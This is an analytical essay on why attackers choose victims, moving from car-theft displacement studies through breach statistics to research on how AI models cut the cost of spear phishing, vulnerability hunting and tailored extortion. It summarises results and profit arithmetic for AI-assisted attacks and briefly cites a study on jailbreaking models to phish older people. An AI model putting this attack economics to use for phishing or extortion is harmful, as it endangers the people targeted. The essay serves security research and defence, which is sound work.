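A thief who can tell which cars are protected has a reason to steal an unprotected one instead. Thieves can't tell which cars have Lojack, a hidden radio tracker, because owners don't advertise it with a sticker. After a theft, the company switches the tracker on and the police follow the signal.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied how Lojack trackers affected the theft of other people's cars. Lojack reached different American markets at different times, beginning with Massachusetts in 1986, so they could relate changes in theft to its arrival. In central cities, every three trackers prevented about one theft a year, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*. Car theft fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark after Lojack arrived, but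 these are simple before-and-after figures, and the trackers can't account for the whole decline. Ayres and Levitt found that other crimes changed little and that buyers received less than 10% of a tracker's total benefit.

Only about 2% of cars had a tracker, but this put professional thieves at much greater risk than someone who steals one car a year. A thief who steals 100 cars at random has an 87% chance of taking at least one with a tracker (1 − 0.98^100), and that car can lead the police to the workshop where the thieves dismantle the others.

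In Mexico, Ford installed the same tracker in certain new models in some states and publicised which ones. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), an early draft of the research, estimated that thefts of these cars fell by about 55%. Most of the prevented thefts moved to neighbouring states without Lojack, especially to the same models. Thefts did not change significantly in distant states, or among unprotected cars in the states with Lojack. Thieves evidently wanted those models and were prepared to travel for them, but not very far. The tracker was the same as in Boston, so the difference suggests that displacement depends heavily on whether an offender can identify an unprotected alternative.

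### How often crime moves

The evidence is against the claim, made by some critics of crime prevention, that displacement is inevitable. Barnes, a criminologist, traces this claim to "hydraulic" theories in which offenders feel almost compelled to commit crimes, so blocking one crime produces another. *Displacement* (Hesseling, 1994) reviewed 55 studies, of which 22 found no displacement. Where crime did move, it was usually only part of the crime prevented. Hesseling expected offenders to switch most readily to targets they already knew, or to crimes with similar choice-structuring properties.

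In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers published a larger review of 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing the circumstances of a crime rather than the offender. The evaluations contained 574 observations, since one evaluation could look for displacement to several places or types of crime. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell among targets that the project hadn't protected, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. This may happen because offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends, as with the hidden trackers.

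The 26% is a share of observations, not of crimes, so it can't show how much crime moved. For that, researchers use the weighted displacement quotient. Let A be crime in the protected area, B crime in a surrounding buffer zone and C crime in a comparison area, before (0) and after (1) the change:

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Suppose each area starts with 100 burglaries. After a project, the protected area has 60, the buffer zone 110 and the comparison area still 100. The quotient is 0.10/−0.40, or −0.25, meaning that a quarter of the prevented burglaries moved to the buffer zone. At −1, displacement would cancel the whole gain, while a positive quotient would mean that the buffer zone benefited too. Guerette and Bowers could assess the overall result this way for only 13 studies. In those, displacement tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

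Bowers and colleagues reached a compatible result in a 2011 meta-analysis of police operations concentrated on small areas. Crime fell where the police went and, on average, did not change significantly in the surrounding areas, though the trend there was towards less crime.

These reviews probably miss some displacement. A researcher can count burglaries in the next street, but may never notice a burglar who has moved across the city or started selling drugs. Hesseling notes that if several forms of displacement happen at once, measuring the total may be impossible. Still, most offenders could move to nearby areas most easily, and displacement there is usually partial or absent.

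### Offenders with a fixed aim

Most of these thieves wanted money or a ride home and didn't need a particular car. Terrorists have an aim they're less willing to abandon. In 1993 Walter Enders and Todd Sandler published an analysis of transnational terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988, using a statistical method that tracks how several types of attack rise and fall together. They found that after airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings dropped but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on the buildings fell and assassinations rose.

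The embassy result is closer to the problem of a targeted attacker. A group that wants to hurt American diplomats can't do so by attacking another country's less protected embassy, so it waits until the diplomats leave the building. Hijackers may need hostages and publicity but not the passengers of a particular aircraft, so they have more freedom in choosing victims.

The evidence has limits. Screening wasn't the only change in 1973. The United States and Cuba, a favourite destination for hijackers, also signed an agreement that year to return or prosecute them. Counts of incidents also can't show whether the new attacks did as much harm as the old ones. A group with a fixed aim is more likely to substitute one kind of attack for another, but the substitute may be less effective. For example, a group that turns from seizing an aircraft with 200 passengers to kidnapping one official may achieve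 much less.

### Crime without distance

The theories apply online with some changes. A server with a known flaw is a suitable target, and a bank's fraud team can act as a guardian. But burglars and car thieves have to be near their targets, and find many of them while going about their day. The scanner that reached Gruen's decoy server could try an address on another continent as easily as a nearby one. There is no obvious buffer zone around a server, so the percentages from street crime can't be applied directly.

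The ease of finding victims affects Herley's two kinds of business differently. A ransomware gang that spends days breaking into each company resembles a professional car thief. It can attack only a limited number of companies, and if one resists, the gang can easily find another anywhere in the world. Displacement between victims could therefore be more complete than it was for car theft in the Netherlands, where the supply of unprotected cars shrank every year.

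A mass attacker has little need to switch targets, because a program that tries every address will attack the rest of the list whether or not the first victim resists. An owner who fixes a flaw therefore doesn't push the attack onto somebody else, so every fixed machine is a net gain.

The comparison between Britain and West Germany suggests that how a defence spreads matters as much as the defence itself. A software maker that automatically sends a fix to every copy of a program is doing roughly what West Germany did when it required steering locks on all cars. One that improves security only in its newest product leaves its older products exposed, as Britain did with older cars, and attackers can find all of those products online within hours. The Lojack studies also support defences that attackers can't see, such as decoy accounts and silent monitoring, because these make every target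 riskier to someone who attacks many.

The immobiliser's long success is harder to repeat with digital defences. Even after a professional worked out how to defeat an immobiliser, the next thief still needed equipment, training and a few minutes beside the car. Someone who writes a program to defeat a digital defence can give it to thousands of people who don't understand how it works. Small obstacles discouraged joyriders because each joyrider had to overcome them personally, which an unskilled attacker with a good tool often doesn't have to do.

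## What cyber incident records show

Investigators of computer break-ins rarely meet the intruders, so they can't ask them how they chose a victim, as criminologists could with burglars. They have to infer from logs, malware and ransom notes whether the intruder targeted the victim or came across it by chance. Even so, their case records are the largest body of evidence on which attacks succeed and against whom.

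### How an incident gets its label

The American telecommunications company Verizon publishes an annual report on data breaches. To compare cases from different investigators, it developed the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS), which anyone may use. In VERIS, an attack is opportunistic if the attacker went after the victim because it had a weakness the attacker knew how to exploit. An attack is targeted if the attacker chose the victim first and then looked for weaknesses. Neither definition mentions the attacker's skill.

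The *Response* section of the VERIS documentation allows only one answer per incident to the question of whether an attack was opportunistic or targeted, so a coder can't record that a gang broke into a hundred companies indiscriminately and then chose the three richest. The answer is also somewhat subjective, according to the documentation.

The people who code incidents vary in how much they know about them. One coder may have examined the victim's machines, while another has only a summary or a public notice. Almost a hundred organisations, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers, supplied data for Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon's investigators code their own cases, some partners code theirs, and Verizon converts the rest from the partners' own formats.

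Even deciding who the victim is takes judgement. Spitler (2017), in *This framework ain't big enough for the both of us*, explains that one attack often runs through devices belonging to several organisations, and that recording the whole chain as a single incident can be a disservice. According to Verizon, attackers in 2025 stole the digital keys that connected Salesloft Drift, a sales application, to its customers' Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy the customers' data. An analyst could reasonably call this attack targeted if the software vendor is treated as the victim, or opportunistic if each customer is, since the attackers robbed companies that happened to use the product.

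Verizon's early reports classed 83% of victims as targets of opportunity in the 2011 edition, 79% in 2012 and 75% in 2013. According to Dark Reading's *How Attackers Choose Which Vulnerabilities To Exploit*, Verizon concluded that attackers hadn't preselected most victims but had found an easily exploitable weakness. The decline is poor evidence of a move towards targeted attacks, because Verizon was adding contributors who saw different kinds of case. Many of the victims in the 2011 edition were small hotels, restaurants and shops.

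The headline findings for 2026 include no split between opportunistic and targeted attacks. They mostly describe how attackers got in, which is easier to establish than why they picked the victim.

### Old flaws and stolen passwords

Verizon reports that attackers began 31% of breaches in the year to October 2025 by exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. The share that began with stolen credentials, mostly passwords, fell from 22% to 13%. Part of that fall is because Verizon now separately counts pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to talk someone into helping. Without this change, the share for credentials would have been 16%. Attackers used stolen credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches.

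Spies can also use unpatched flaws and stolen passwords, so neither route proves that an attack was opportunistic. Sensors that record attempts to exploit known flaws provide better evidence. In February 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA had 1,526 entries in its catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. One of Verizon's partners had detected attacks on 991 of them in the previous 12 months. Attackers exploited nearly half of these on an average of 96% of days, and four-fifths of that group dated from before 2024. Such constant use of old flaws looks much more like automated scanning than like the work of people studying particular victims.

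These attackers have plenty of potential victims. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in their systems in 2025, compared with 38% in 2024, and the median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. One reason is that the typical organisation had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11. The share of detected instances of these flaws still open after four weeks rose from 27% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, whereas the supply of unprotected Dutch cars kept shrinking.

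About 96% of the recorded ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew had fewer than 1,000 employees. Verizon describes small organisations as disproportionately affected, but judging that requires comparing their share of victims with their share of all organisations. In the United States, about 99.7% of firms with employees have fewer than 500. If proportions are similar elsewhere, organisations with 1,000 or more employees are at most 0.3% of firms but about 4% of victims, which is at least 13 times their share of firms.

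That doesn't mean attackers prefer large organisations. A large company has more machines and employees to attack, and break-ins there are probably more likely to come to the attention of one of Verizon's contributors. It may also be better at stopping attacks before they become serious. In the security company Sophos' survey *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. If attackers hit both groups equally often, the smaller organisations would suffer about 20% more completed attacks.

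Victim counts are also a poor measure of harm. A tally of breaches gives a breach at a dental office the same weight as the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped the company's business for five weeks and affected about 5,000 other organisations, with an estimated loss of £1.9 billion.

### Why attackers keep using the same exploits

Opportunistic attackers may not care whom they attack, but they still have to decide which software to attack. Collins and colleagues expected them to choose the software with the most users. They tested this by studying worms that spread through five file-sharing networks between January 2003 and December 2005. These worms copied themselves into a user's shared folder under a name such as the title of a new film, and spread when other people downloaded them. The networks worked in similar ways, so differences in technical difficulty were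 less likely to hide the effect of the number of users. Collins and colleagues counted new worms separately from variants, which are modified versions of existing worms.

The number of users did not significantly predict how many new worms or variants appeared each month. Collins and colleagues then compared each network's share of users with its share of worms. Market share did not significantly predict a network's share of new worms (estimate 0.39, standard error 0.44), but it did predict its share of variants. Each extra percentage point of market share went with roughly 0.63 points more of the variants (standard error 0.29). They concluded that opportunists modify the worms that let them reach more people.

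This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The paper marks the result for variants as significant at the 1% level, but the estimate is only 2.2 times its standard error, which implies a p-value of about 3%. The estimates are also too imprecise to show that variants and new worms respond differently to market share. They differ by 0.24, with a standard error of about 0.53 if the two estimates are independent.

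Many worm writers also avoided choosing a single network. Of the 144 new worms, 78 could spread through more than one, in some cases by copying themselves into every folder named "share". Another 62 attacked only FastTrack, the network that the program Kazaa used. Collins and colleagues suggest that its popularity in the United States may explain this.

Larger datasets show much more clearly that attackers concentrate on a few weaknesses. Allodi's *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* analyses records from the security company Symantec of 75.7 million attacks on 374 software flaws between 2009 and 2012. The most-attacked 5% of Windows flaws, about four of the 87, received 91% of the 47.3 million attacks on Windows. The top 5% of flaws in office and email programs received 94% of attacks on those programs, and the top 10% of browser flaws received 91% of attacks on browsers. Attacks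 on plug-ins such as Flash Player were less concentrated, with the top 10% of flaws receiving only 31%.

All 374 were flaws that somebody had exploited, and most published flaws never reach that stage. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite earlier research that found a real risk of mass attack from only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. They explain this by the cost of developing an exploit, which is high compared with the cost of continuing to use one. Suppose there are N machines, a fraction θ of them have a certain flaw, and owners fix it at a rate λ. The number still vulnerable after time t is

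N(t) = N·θ·e^(−λt)

An attacker who already has a working exploit can keep earning from vulnerable machines at almost no cost. Paying for a new exploit makes sense only when too few vulnerable machines remain for the old one to bring in enough profit. Allodi and colleagues cite a finding that it can take more than six months for 90% of vulnerable systems to receive a patch. Suppose it takes exactly six, with the same share of the remaining machines patched each month. A flaw that starts on a million machines will still be open on about 464,000 after two months and on 100,000 after six, so the attacker can put off paying for a new exploit.

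The model predicts that mass attackers will generally exploit only one flaw in each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new exploits. Allodi and colleagues found support for these predictions in two million attack signatures from Symantec. Attackers can follow this pattern without coordinating because they mostly buy or rent exploits from the same underground markets and have to replace them at about the same time.

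Verizon has newer evidence that attackers eventually move on from a flaw. Using six years of data on about 1,000 flaws, it estimated the chance that attackers would exploit a flaw again within the next 30 days. That chance roughly halves once a flaw has gone 30 days without an attack, halves again by 90 days and again by about nine months. After a year without an attack, it is about the same as for a flaw that nobody has ever exploited. Whether attackers are using a flaw now is therefore a better guide to the danger than the flaw's age.

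A defender who faces only mass attackers can use these findings to decide what to fix first, but they are much less reassuring for someone a targeted attacker has chosen. Symantec's data came mostly from consumers' machines, and as Allodi acknowledges, a single targeted attack would be negligible among millions of others. The work-averse model also assumes that exploits are expensive to develop, so attackers would have less reason to wait if exploits became cheaper to develop.

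### When ransomware gangs become selective

Ransomware, which appeared in 48% of the breaches in the 2026 report, is the hardest kind of attack to label as opportunistic or targeted. Gangs often acquire access to companies indiscriminately, then choose which ones to pursue.

In the first stage of an attack, the victim's weak security seems to matter most. Verizon describes many ransomware attacks on small businesses as opportunistic, and thinks the victim's industry and revenue mattered less than its compromised passwords (38% of cases) or unpatched devices at the edge of its network (29%).

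Some gangs buy access from specialists called initial access brokers instead of breaking in themselves. An ordinary account on a company's network typically costs about $700 and an administrator's account about $1,300. Of the offers Verizon could classify, 44% were for access to a virtual private network, which employees use to connect from home. Some relied on flaws in Microsoft's email servers that had been publicly known for two or three years.

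Access is cheap compared with what a successful attack can bring in. The median ransom payment in 2025 was $139,875, so a gang could recover the price of an administrator's account if 1 purchase in about 108 led to a payment of that size. But someone has to explore the network, find the important files and negotiate with the victim, and the gang may have to share the proceeds. These costs rise with every company attacked. Herley's model therefore predicts that a gang will be selective about which companies it works on, even if it gains access to companies indiscriminately.

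Criminals' own words support this. In 2021 the intelligence firm KELA examined forum posts by people who wanted to buy access, many of them involved in ransomware. Among buyers who set a minimum revenue for victims, the average minimum was $100 million. Some buyers refused to buy access to hospitals or schools. Internal chats leaked in 2022 from Conti, then one of the largest ransomware gangs, show that it budgeted for commercial databases such as ZoomInfo, which it could use to look up a company's finances.

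Buyers' preference for companies with $100 million in revenue can be consistent with a victim list that is 96% small organisations. A company with that revenue might have only 400 employees, which would make it small by Verizon's definition. Forum posts also describe what buyers would like, and a gang short of money may settle for a smaller company. Verizon reports that 69% of victims refused to pay in 2025, up from 65% the year before, and it expects gangs to pursue a wider range of victims as a result.

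A gang that ranks companies by revenue is still opportunistic, because it would drop any of them for a richer or easier one. As the intrusion proceeds, however, it becomes more like a targeted attack for the company. Intruders who have spent several days mapping the company's network have less reason to start again elsewhere, so being slightly better protected than a competitor no longer helps much.

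Some ransomware attacks are targeted from the start. Several of the best-known attacks in the 2026 data began with pretexting, such as a caller pretending to be an employee who needed a new password. The caller had to choose the company first. Pretexting was the way in for only 6% of all breaches, but the large companies it affected may account for a much larger share of the damage.

Investigators have also tried to trace ransomware attacks back to leaked credentials. Verizon found that 73% of ransomware victims had a credential leak within the year, and that half of those victims had one in the 95 days before the gang named them publicly. This timing is weak evidence that the leaks led to the attacks. Small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year. If seven leaks were spread randomly over a year, the chance of at least one in any 95-day period would be 88% (1 − (270/365)^7).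 Leaks probably come in clusters, which would lower that figure, but finding one shortly before an attack is still unsurprising.

### Whether basic precautions work

If most attackers are looking for known flaws and stolen passwords, patching and a second login step should stop many of them. A 2019 study by Google researchers measured how well the same login defences worked against different kinds of attacker. A code texted to the account owner's phone blocked 100% of automated attempts to get into Google accounts, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks. A prompt on the owner's phone blocked 100%, 99% and 90% respectively.

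Targeted attackers therefore got past the text message six times as often as bulk phishers, and past the prompt ten times as often. An ordinary precaution still stopped most targeted attacks. These rates apply to accounts with a phone available for the check, whose owners may differ from other users. They also cover only login attempts, so they don't show how many attackers later reached the same person another way.

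The evidence for organisations is less direct. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic controls, including firewalls, prompt updates and limits on who has access to what. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

The controls probably don't account for the whole difference. An organisation that seeks certification may already have careful managers and competent technical staff, and one that depends on obsolete software may never apply. This selection probably makes the controls look more effective than they are, whereas selection may have made Australia's non-standard immobilisers look worse than they were. A more convincing study would follow similar organisations before and after certification and separate claims for opportunistic attacks from the rest.

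Attacks can also prompt a whole group of customers to improve their security. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to break into the accounts of customers of Snowflake, a company that stores data for other businesses. Verizon later found that 14% of organisations had a Snowflake administrator account without a second login step, compared with 37% on cloud computing platforms in general. Verizon thinks most customers had learned from the attacks. However, the comparison covers only one point in time, and Snowflake had also begun to require the second step on new accounts, so customers' own decisions may not fully explain the lower figure.

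### What the records leave out

Breach records contain almost no failed attacks. An attack enters Verizon's breach figures only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, and a contributor receives a detailed enough account of it. The scanner that hit Gruen's decoy would not appear in them. Most failed attempts are probably opportunistic, so the records greatly understate the amount of opportunistic activity. They also can't be used to calculate the success rate of either opportunistic or targeted attacks.

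Among successful attacks, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Ransomware gangs announce themselves to their victims and often publish the names of those who don't pay, which makes their attacks easy to count. Some of those names are false. Verizon compared the gangs' lists with payments to their known cryptocurrency wallets and found that, for the median gang, about 9% of the listed victims had paid, compared with 31% of victims in its other data. Part of the gap arises because victims who pay quickly may never be listed, but Verizon suspects that gangs also invent victims or reuse old ones to look more successful.

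The records also omit most attacks on private individuals, because Verizon excludes incidents that didn't harm an organisation. A man who reads his former partner's messages is among the clearest examples of a targeted attacker, but he will almost never appear in these figures. The lack of low-skill, high-focus attackers in the records is therefore not evidence that such people are rare.

For the remaining attacks, coders must infer intent from incomplete evidence. Suppose an investigator finds a victim's annual accounts on a gang's server. The gang might have chosen the company because of its revenue, or it might have downloaded the accounts after breaking in to decide how much to demand. The documents look the same in either case, so only a reliable timeline could show which happened.

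State-affiliated attackers, who are more likely to choose specific victims, account for nearly 15% of the breaches in the 2026 report. The share reaches 36% in Asia and the Pacific, though Verizon attributes some of the regional difference to which organisations supply its data. Spies also try to remain unnoticed, and classified cases are less likely to reach Verizon. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian intelligence hid a back door in updates to widely used network software. Customers began installing the updates in March 2020, and nobody exposed the operation until December. VERIS recommends dating an incident from the initial compromise, and the 2026 edition covers incidents up to the end of October 2025. A spy who broke in that October and stayed hidden as long as the SolarWinds attackers did would still have been undetected when Verizon published its figures.

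## How AI lowers the cost of tailored attacks

Most of the attackers in these records reused old flaws and stolen passwords, because studying each victim would have taken too much time. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues predicted that AI would change this. Like Herley, they described a trade-off between the scale of an attack and its effectiveness. Their main example was spear phishing, which takes skilled work for every victim because the attacker writes each fake message for one particular person. If AI could do part of that work, attackers could send tailored messages in bulk, even in languages they didn't speak.

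The report predicted that mass spear phishing would make attackers "less discriminate in their choice of targets", but also that attacks would become more finely targeted. Both can be true because labour becomes cheaper at different stages of an attack. Cheaper messages let attackers contact people who weren't previously worth the trouble. Cheaper research helps with the classification problem that Herley described, because software can estimate who is wealthy before the attacker spends anything else on them. Choosing the right victims remains important if a human still has to negotiate with each one, but if software does everything, the attacker may as well try everyone.

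Experiments have since confirmed the main prediction for phishing. AI can write tailored emails for a few cents each, and people click on them more often than on generic ones. How much money attackers make from this is much less clear.

### How many more victims become viable

With c for the per-target cost, y for the success rate and v for the amount the attacker can extract, Herley's condition for a viable victim becomes

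y·v > c

so the least valuable victim worth attacking has v = c/y.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An attacker spends $100 on each victim and succeeds 5% of the time, so a victim has to be worth at least $2,000. In a population of a million, 1,000 people are worth that much. Their values follow a Pareto tail, a pattern in which a few people have far more than the rest. The number of people worth more than v is proportional to v^−1.2. AI then cuts the cost to $1, which lowers the threshold to $20. The number of viable victims rises by a factor of

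100^1.2 ≈ 251

or from 1,000 people to about 251,000.

The calculation assumes that the cheap attack succeeds as often as the expensive one, that every part of the cost falls, including the cost of collecting the money, and that the tail continues down to $20. If criminals could get nothing from anyone worth less than $200, the increase would be only about 16-fold.

AI makes about 250 times as many people worth attacking, but the attacker's income rises much less because most of the new victims have little to take. With this exponent, the people above any threshold are worth six times the threshold on average. The original 1,000 are therefore worth an average of $12,000 each, or $12 million in total, while the 251,000 are worth an average of $120 each, or about $30 million. After costs, the attacker's profit grows about 2.5-fold, from $500,000 to about $1.26 million.

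### Flaws in software that few people use

Similar arithmetic applies to software, except that most of the cost comes before the first attack. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who wrote *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express the value of an attack as

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

An attacker has to understand a program before finding a flaw in it, whether it has a thousand users or a million. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) concludes that this fixed effort has kept attackers focused on widely used software. Obscure programs are often easier to break into, but they have too few users to justify the work.

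In 2025 Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI could make obscure programs worth attacking. They chose 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for flaws. It reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, of which three were severe. They told the developers, only one of whom replied and fixed the problem.

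The model's fees came to $270, or $90 for each severe flaw. Carlini and colleagues judged this still too expensive for criminals, because companies with millions of users pay researchers an average of only $501 for reporting a flaw of this type. The comparison is rough, since a criminal could earn more from a flaw than a company would pay for it. If the $90 is spread over 1,000 users, it comes to 9 cents per user.

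The $270 leaves out human work, which is probably the bigger expense. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's mistakes matter little to attackers, because if 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This holds when failures take no extra work. Here 35 of the 54 reports were wrong, and a person had to examine each one because the model couldn't yet build a working attack to test its own findings. These are the kind of false positives Herley describes, which use up an attacker's effort, and a model that could check its own work would remove most of them.

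A later test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, showed a small profit. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*, AI agents examined 2,849 new contracts in a simulation and found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5 could have taken $3,694 by exploiting them, at a cost of $3,476. That is a profit of only 6%, in a setting that favours attackers because a successful exploit yields money directly. But an attacker would have spent only about $1.22 per contract, and nobody had singled out these contracts beforehand.

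### Extortion fitted to each victim

Ordinary ransomware threatens every victim in much the same way. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could work out what a particular person would pay to keep secret, using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company. Given all of one man's emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly concluded that he was having an affair with a colleague.

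Finding blackmail material this way would have been expensive, because no other model tested could do it reliably and processing the whole collection with this one would have cost several thousand dollars. Simpler searches were cheaper but still hard to justify. Language models found more than 600 passwords in the emails, about twice as many as a conventional tool, but cost at least $60 compared with $1.50. In another test, a model searched a million web images and found 12 containing sensitive financial information. At about one cent per image searched, that came to more than $800 for each one found.

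Carlini and colleagues expected falling prices to change these results. A small model, GPT-4o mini, already identified passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price. A few months later, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) described a laboratory prototype that could carry out an extortion attack for about $0.70 in model fees, including a ransom note based on the victim's files. It argued that smaller victims would become worth attacking. None of these tests measured whether victims would pay.

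### Testing tailored phishing on people

The evidence on phishing is better, because researchers can send harmless emails and count the clicks. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a study of 112 people, up to 79% clicked on emails that humans had designed using psychological techniques, compared with up to 44% for emails written by GPT-4.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, reported that AI now matched human specialists at spear phishing. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. One group received an ordinary phishing email, another an email from human specialists, and a third emails that AI had researched and written for each person. For the fourth group, AI did the same work, but a human could correct it. The AI's profiles of the recipients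 were accurate and useful 88% of the time.

An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), shows that the human specialists wrote one email about research jobs and sent it to everyone in their group, so the study didn't quite compare AI with human spear phishers. In the study, individually tailored AI emails did about as well as one good human email sent to a fairly uniform audience. With only about 25 people in each group, the AI's true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%.

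Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university, starting with only their email addresses. For 3,310 people with some public information online, small open-weight models searched the web results, wrote a profile and composed an email. A researcher also spent seven minutes on each of 100 other people, using the same kind of information.

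| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 101 | 7,741 |
| **Clicked on a generic email** | 12% | 3.7% (written by AI), 4.1% (written by a human) |
| **Clicked on an email tailored by AI** | 54%, or 56% with human corrections | 10.0% |
| **Clicked on a human specialist's email** | 54% (one email for the whole group) | 24.2% (a separate email for each person) |
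| **Cost of each AI email** | About 4 cents | About 3 cents |

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, tailoring increased clicks by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 compared with generic emails sent to people who had public information online. About 300 recipients of each generic email had such information, and their click rate was roughly 7% for the AI's email and 5% for the human's. Czybik and colleagues say that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, but this overstates its effect because most people who received a generic email had no public information online and may have differed in other ways.

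The absolute rates may be higher in other settings, because the university had warned its staff that phishing tests were coming and the researchers deliberately used modest models that an attacker could run privately. The human's 24.2% rate suggests how much room better models had to improve.

Of the people with the most public information, 6.3% clicked on a tailored email, compared with more than 12% of those with less. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the telling details, but when they had only a few facts about someone, they used them more directly. Being hard to research therefore protects people less than it might seem.

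Two other studies provide limited evidence. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 emails that AI had written using public social-media data and found the more personal ones less suspicious. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 clicked. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the AI-written emails worked better than ordinary ones.

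### What a click is worth

To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues write the expected revenue from one email as

r = m·p·q

where p is the chance that the recipient clicks, q is the chance that a click leads to money, and m is the amount, which they put at $136. They had no good data on q, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate online marketing: 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%. At the middle rate, an AI email brings in 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.72. It costs about 9 cents, including a minute of labour at the average global wage.

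The AI phishing system would cost an estimated $16,120 to develop, so an attacker would need to email 9,878 people to break even. The number of recipients needed falls to 2,832 at the high conversion rate and rises to 45,860 at the low rate. The main finding is that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable.

These estimates depend heavily on the 54% click rate. With the 10% click rate from the larger study and the same costs, the break-even point at the middle rate rises to about 69,000 people, and at the low rate the attacker loses money on every email. The model also includes 15 minutes of labour for each generic email, although a mass attacker would write it once and send it to everyone.

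An attacker who already sends generic phishing emails only has to decide whether tailoring is worth the extra 3 cents per person. In the German study, tailored emails got about 3.6 more clicks per 100 people than the AI's generic email, so tailoring pays if a click is worth more than about 83 cents. Heiding and colleagues' assumptions imply that a click is worth 82 cents at the low conversion rate and $3.20 at the middle one. Tailoring probably pays, but its advantage is much smaller than 50-fold.

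The same study's figures allow a more realistic estimate of the number of viable victims than the earlier calculation. Seven minutes of work at the American minimum wage costs about 85 cents, so AI cut the cost of an email 28-fold, but it also cut the click rate by a factor of 2.4. If clicks are a fair guide to success, the lowest value at which a victim is worth attacking fell about 12-fold. The Pareto tail would then give 19 times as many viable victims, rather than the 250 times calculated earlier.

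### Collecting the money

These calculations mostly cover an attack only up to the click. To profit, the attacker still has to get a password, use it to get into an account, and take money that the bank can't recover. Heiding and colleagues leave out the time these later steps take. AI can do some of the work. Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to automate their conversations with ransomware victims, and Heiding and Lermen note that models can now keep up a believable conversation for weeks. But language models don't increase the supply of money mules, who move the stolen money.

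An attack that makes little money can still do great damage. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) reports that the WannaCry attack of 2017 locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid only about $250,000. Investigators attributed the attack to North Korea, and its purpose remains unclear, so profit may not have been the main aim.

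Competition could also reduce profits. If tailored phishing becomes cheap, many criminals will send it to the same people, who have a limited amount to steal and may become more suspicious. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the large profits they predict may last only until people adapt, but neither they nor Czybik and colleagues measured this. In principle, new attackers would keep arriving until the last of them barely covered their costs, so attackers would earn less while victims received more attacks.

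### Cheaper defence

Defenders can use the same models to detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It caught 97% of the phishing and raised no false alarms, although with so few legitimate emails the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails sent to the study's participants, so detection depends heavily on the choice of model and instructions.

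Screening costs $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails. That is less per email than writing an attack, but the defender has to screen every email. If one email in 100 is a tailored phishing attempt, the defender spends 30 to 90 cents for each attempt, while the attacker spends about 3 cents. Screening may still be worth the money for a company that could lose far more from one successful attack. The German university's existing commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails, so in practice much depends on whether organisations replace their current defences.

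*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS), offers a more hopeful account of large-scale attacks. If a million copies of a worm attack the same machine, they usually all succeed or all fail, because each does the same thing. Lohn asks what would happen if AI made every attempt different.

Suppose that a defender has n independent defences and that each fails with probability p. An attack succeeds only if all of them fail, which has probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one of N attacks succeeds is

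L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

and when this chance is small, the number of attacks needed to reach it is approximately

N ≈ L/pⁿ

Each added defence therefore multiplies the number of attacks the defender can withstand by 1/p. In one of Lohn's examples, each defence fails 43% of the time, and ten defences keep the risk from five attacks at about 0.1%. Keeping the same risk against 5,000 attacks takes only about eight more.

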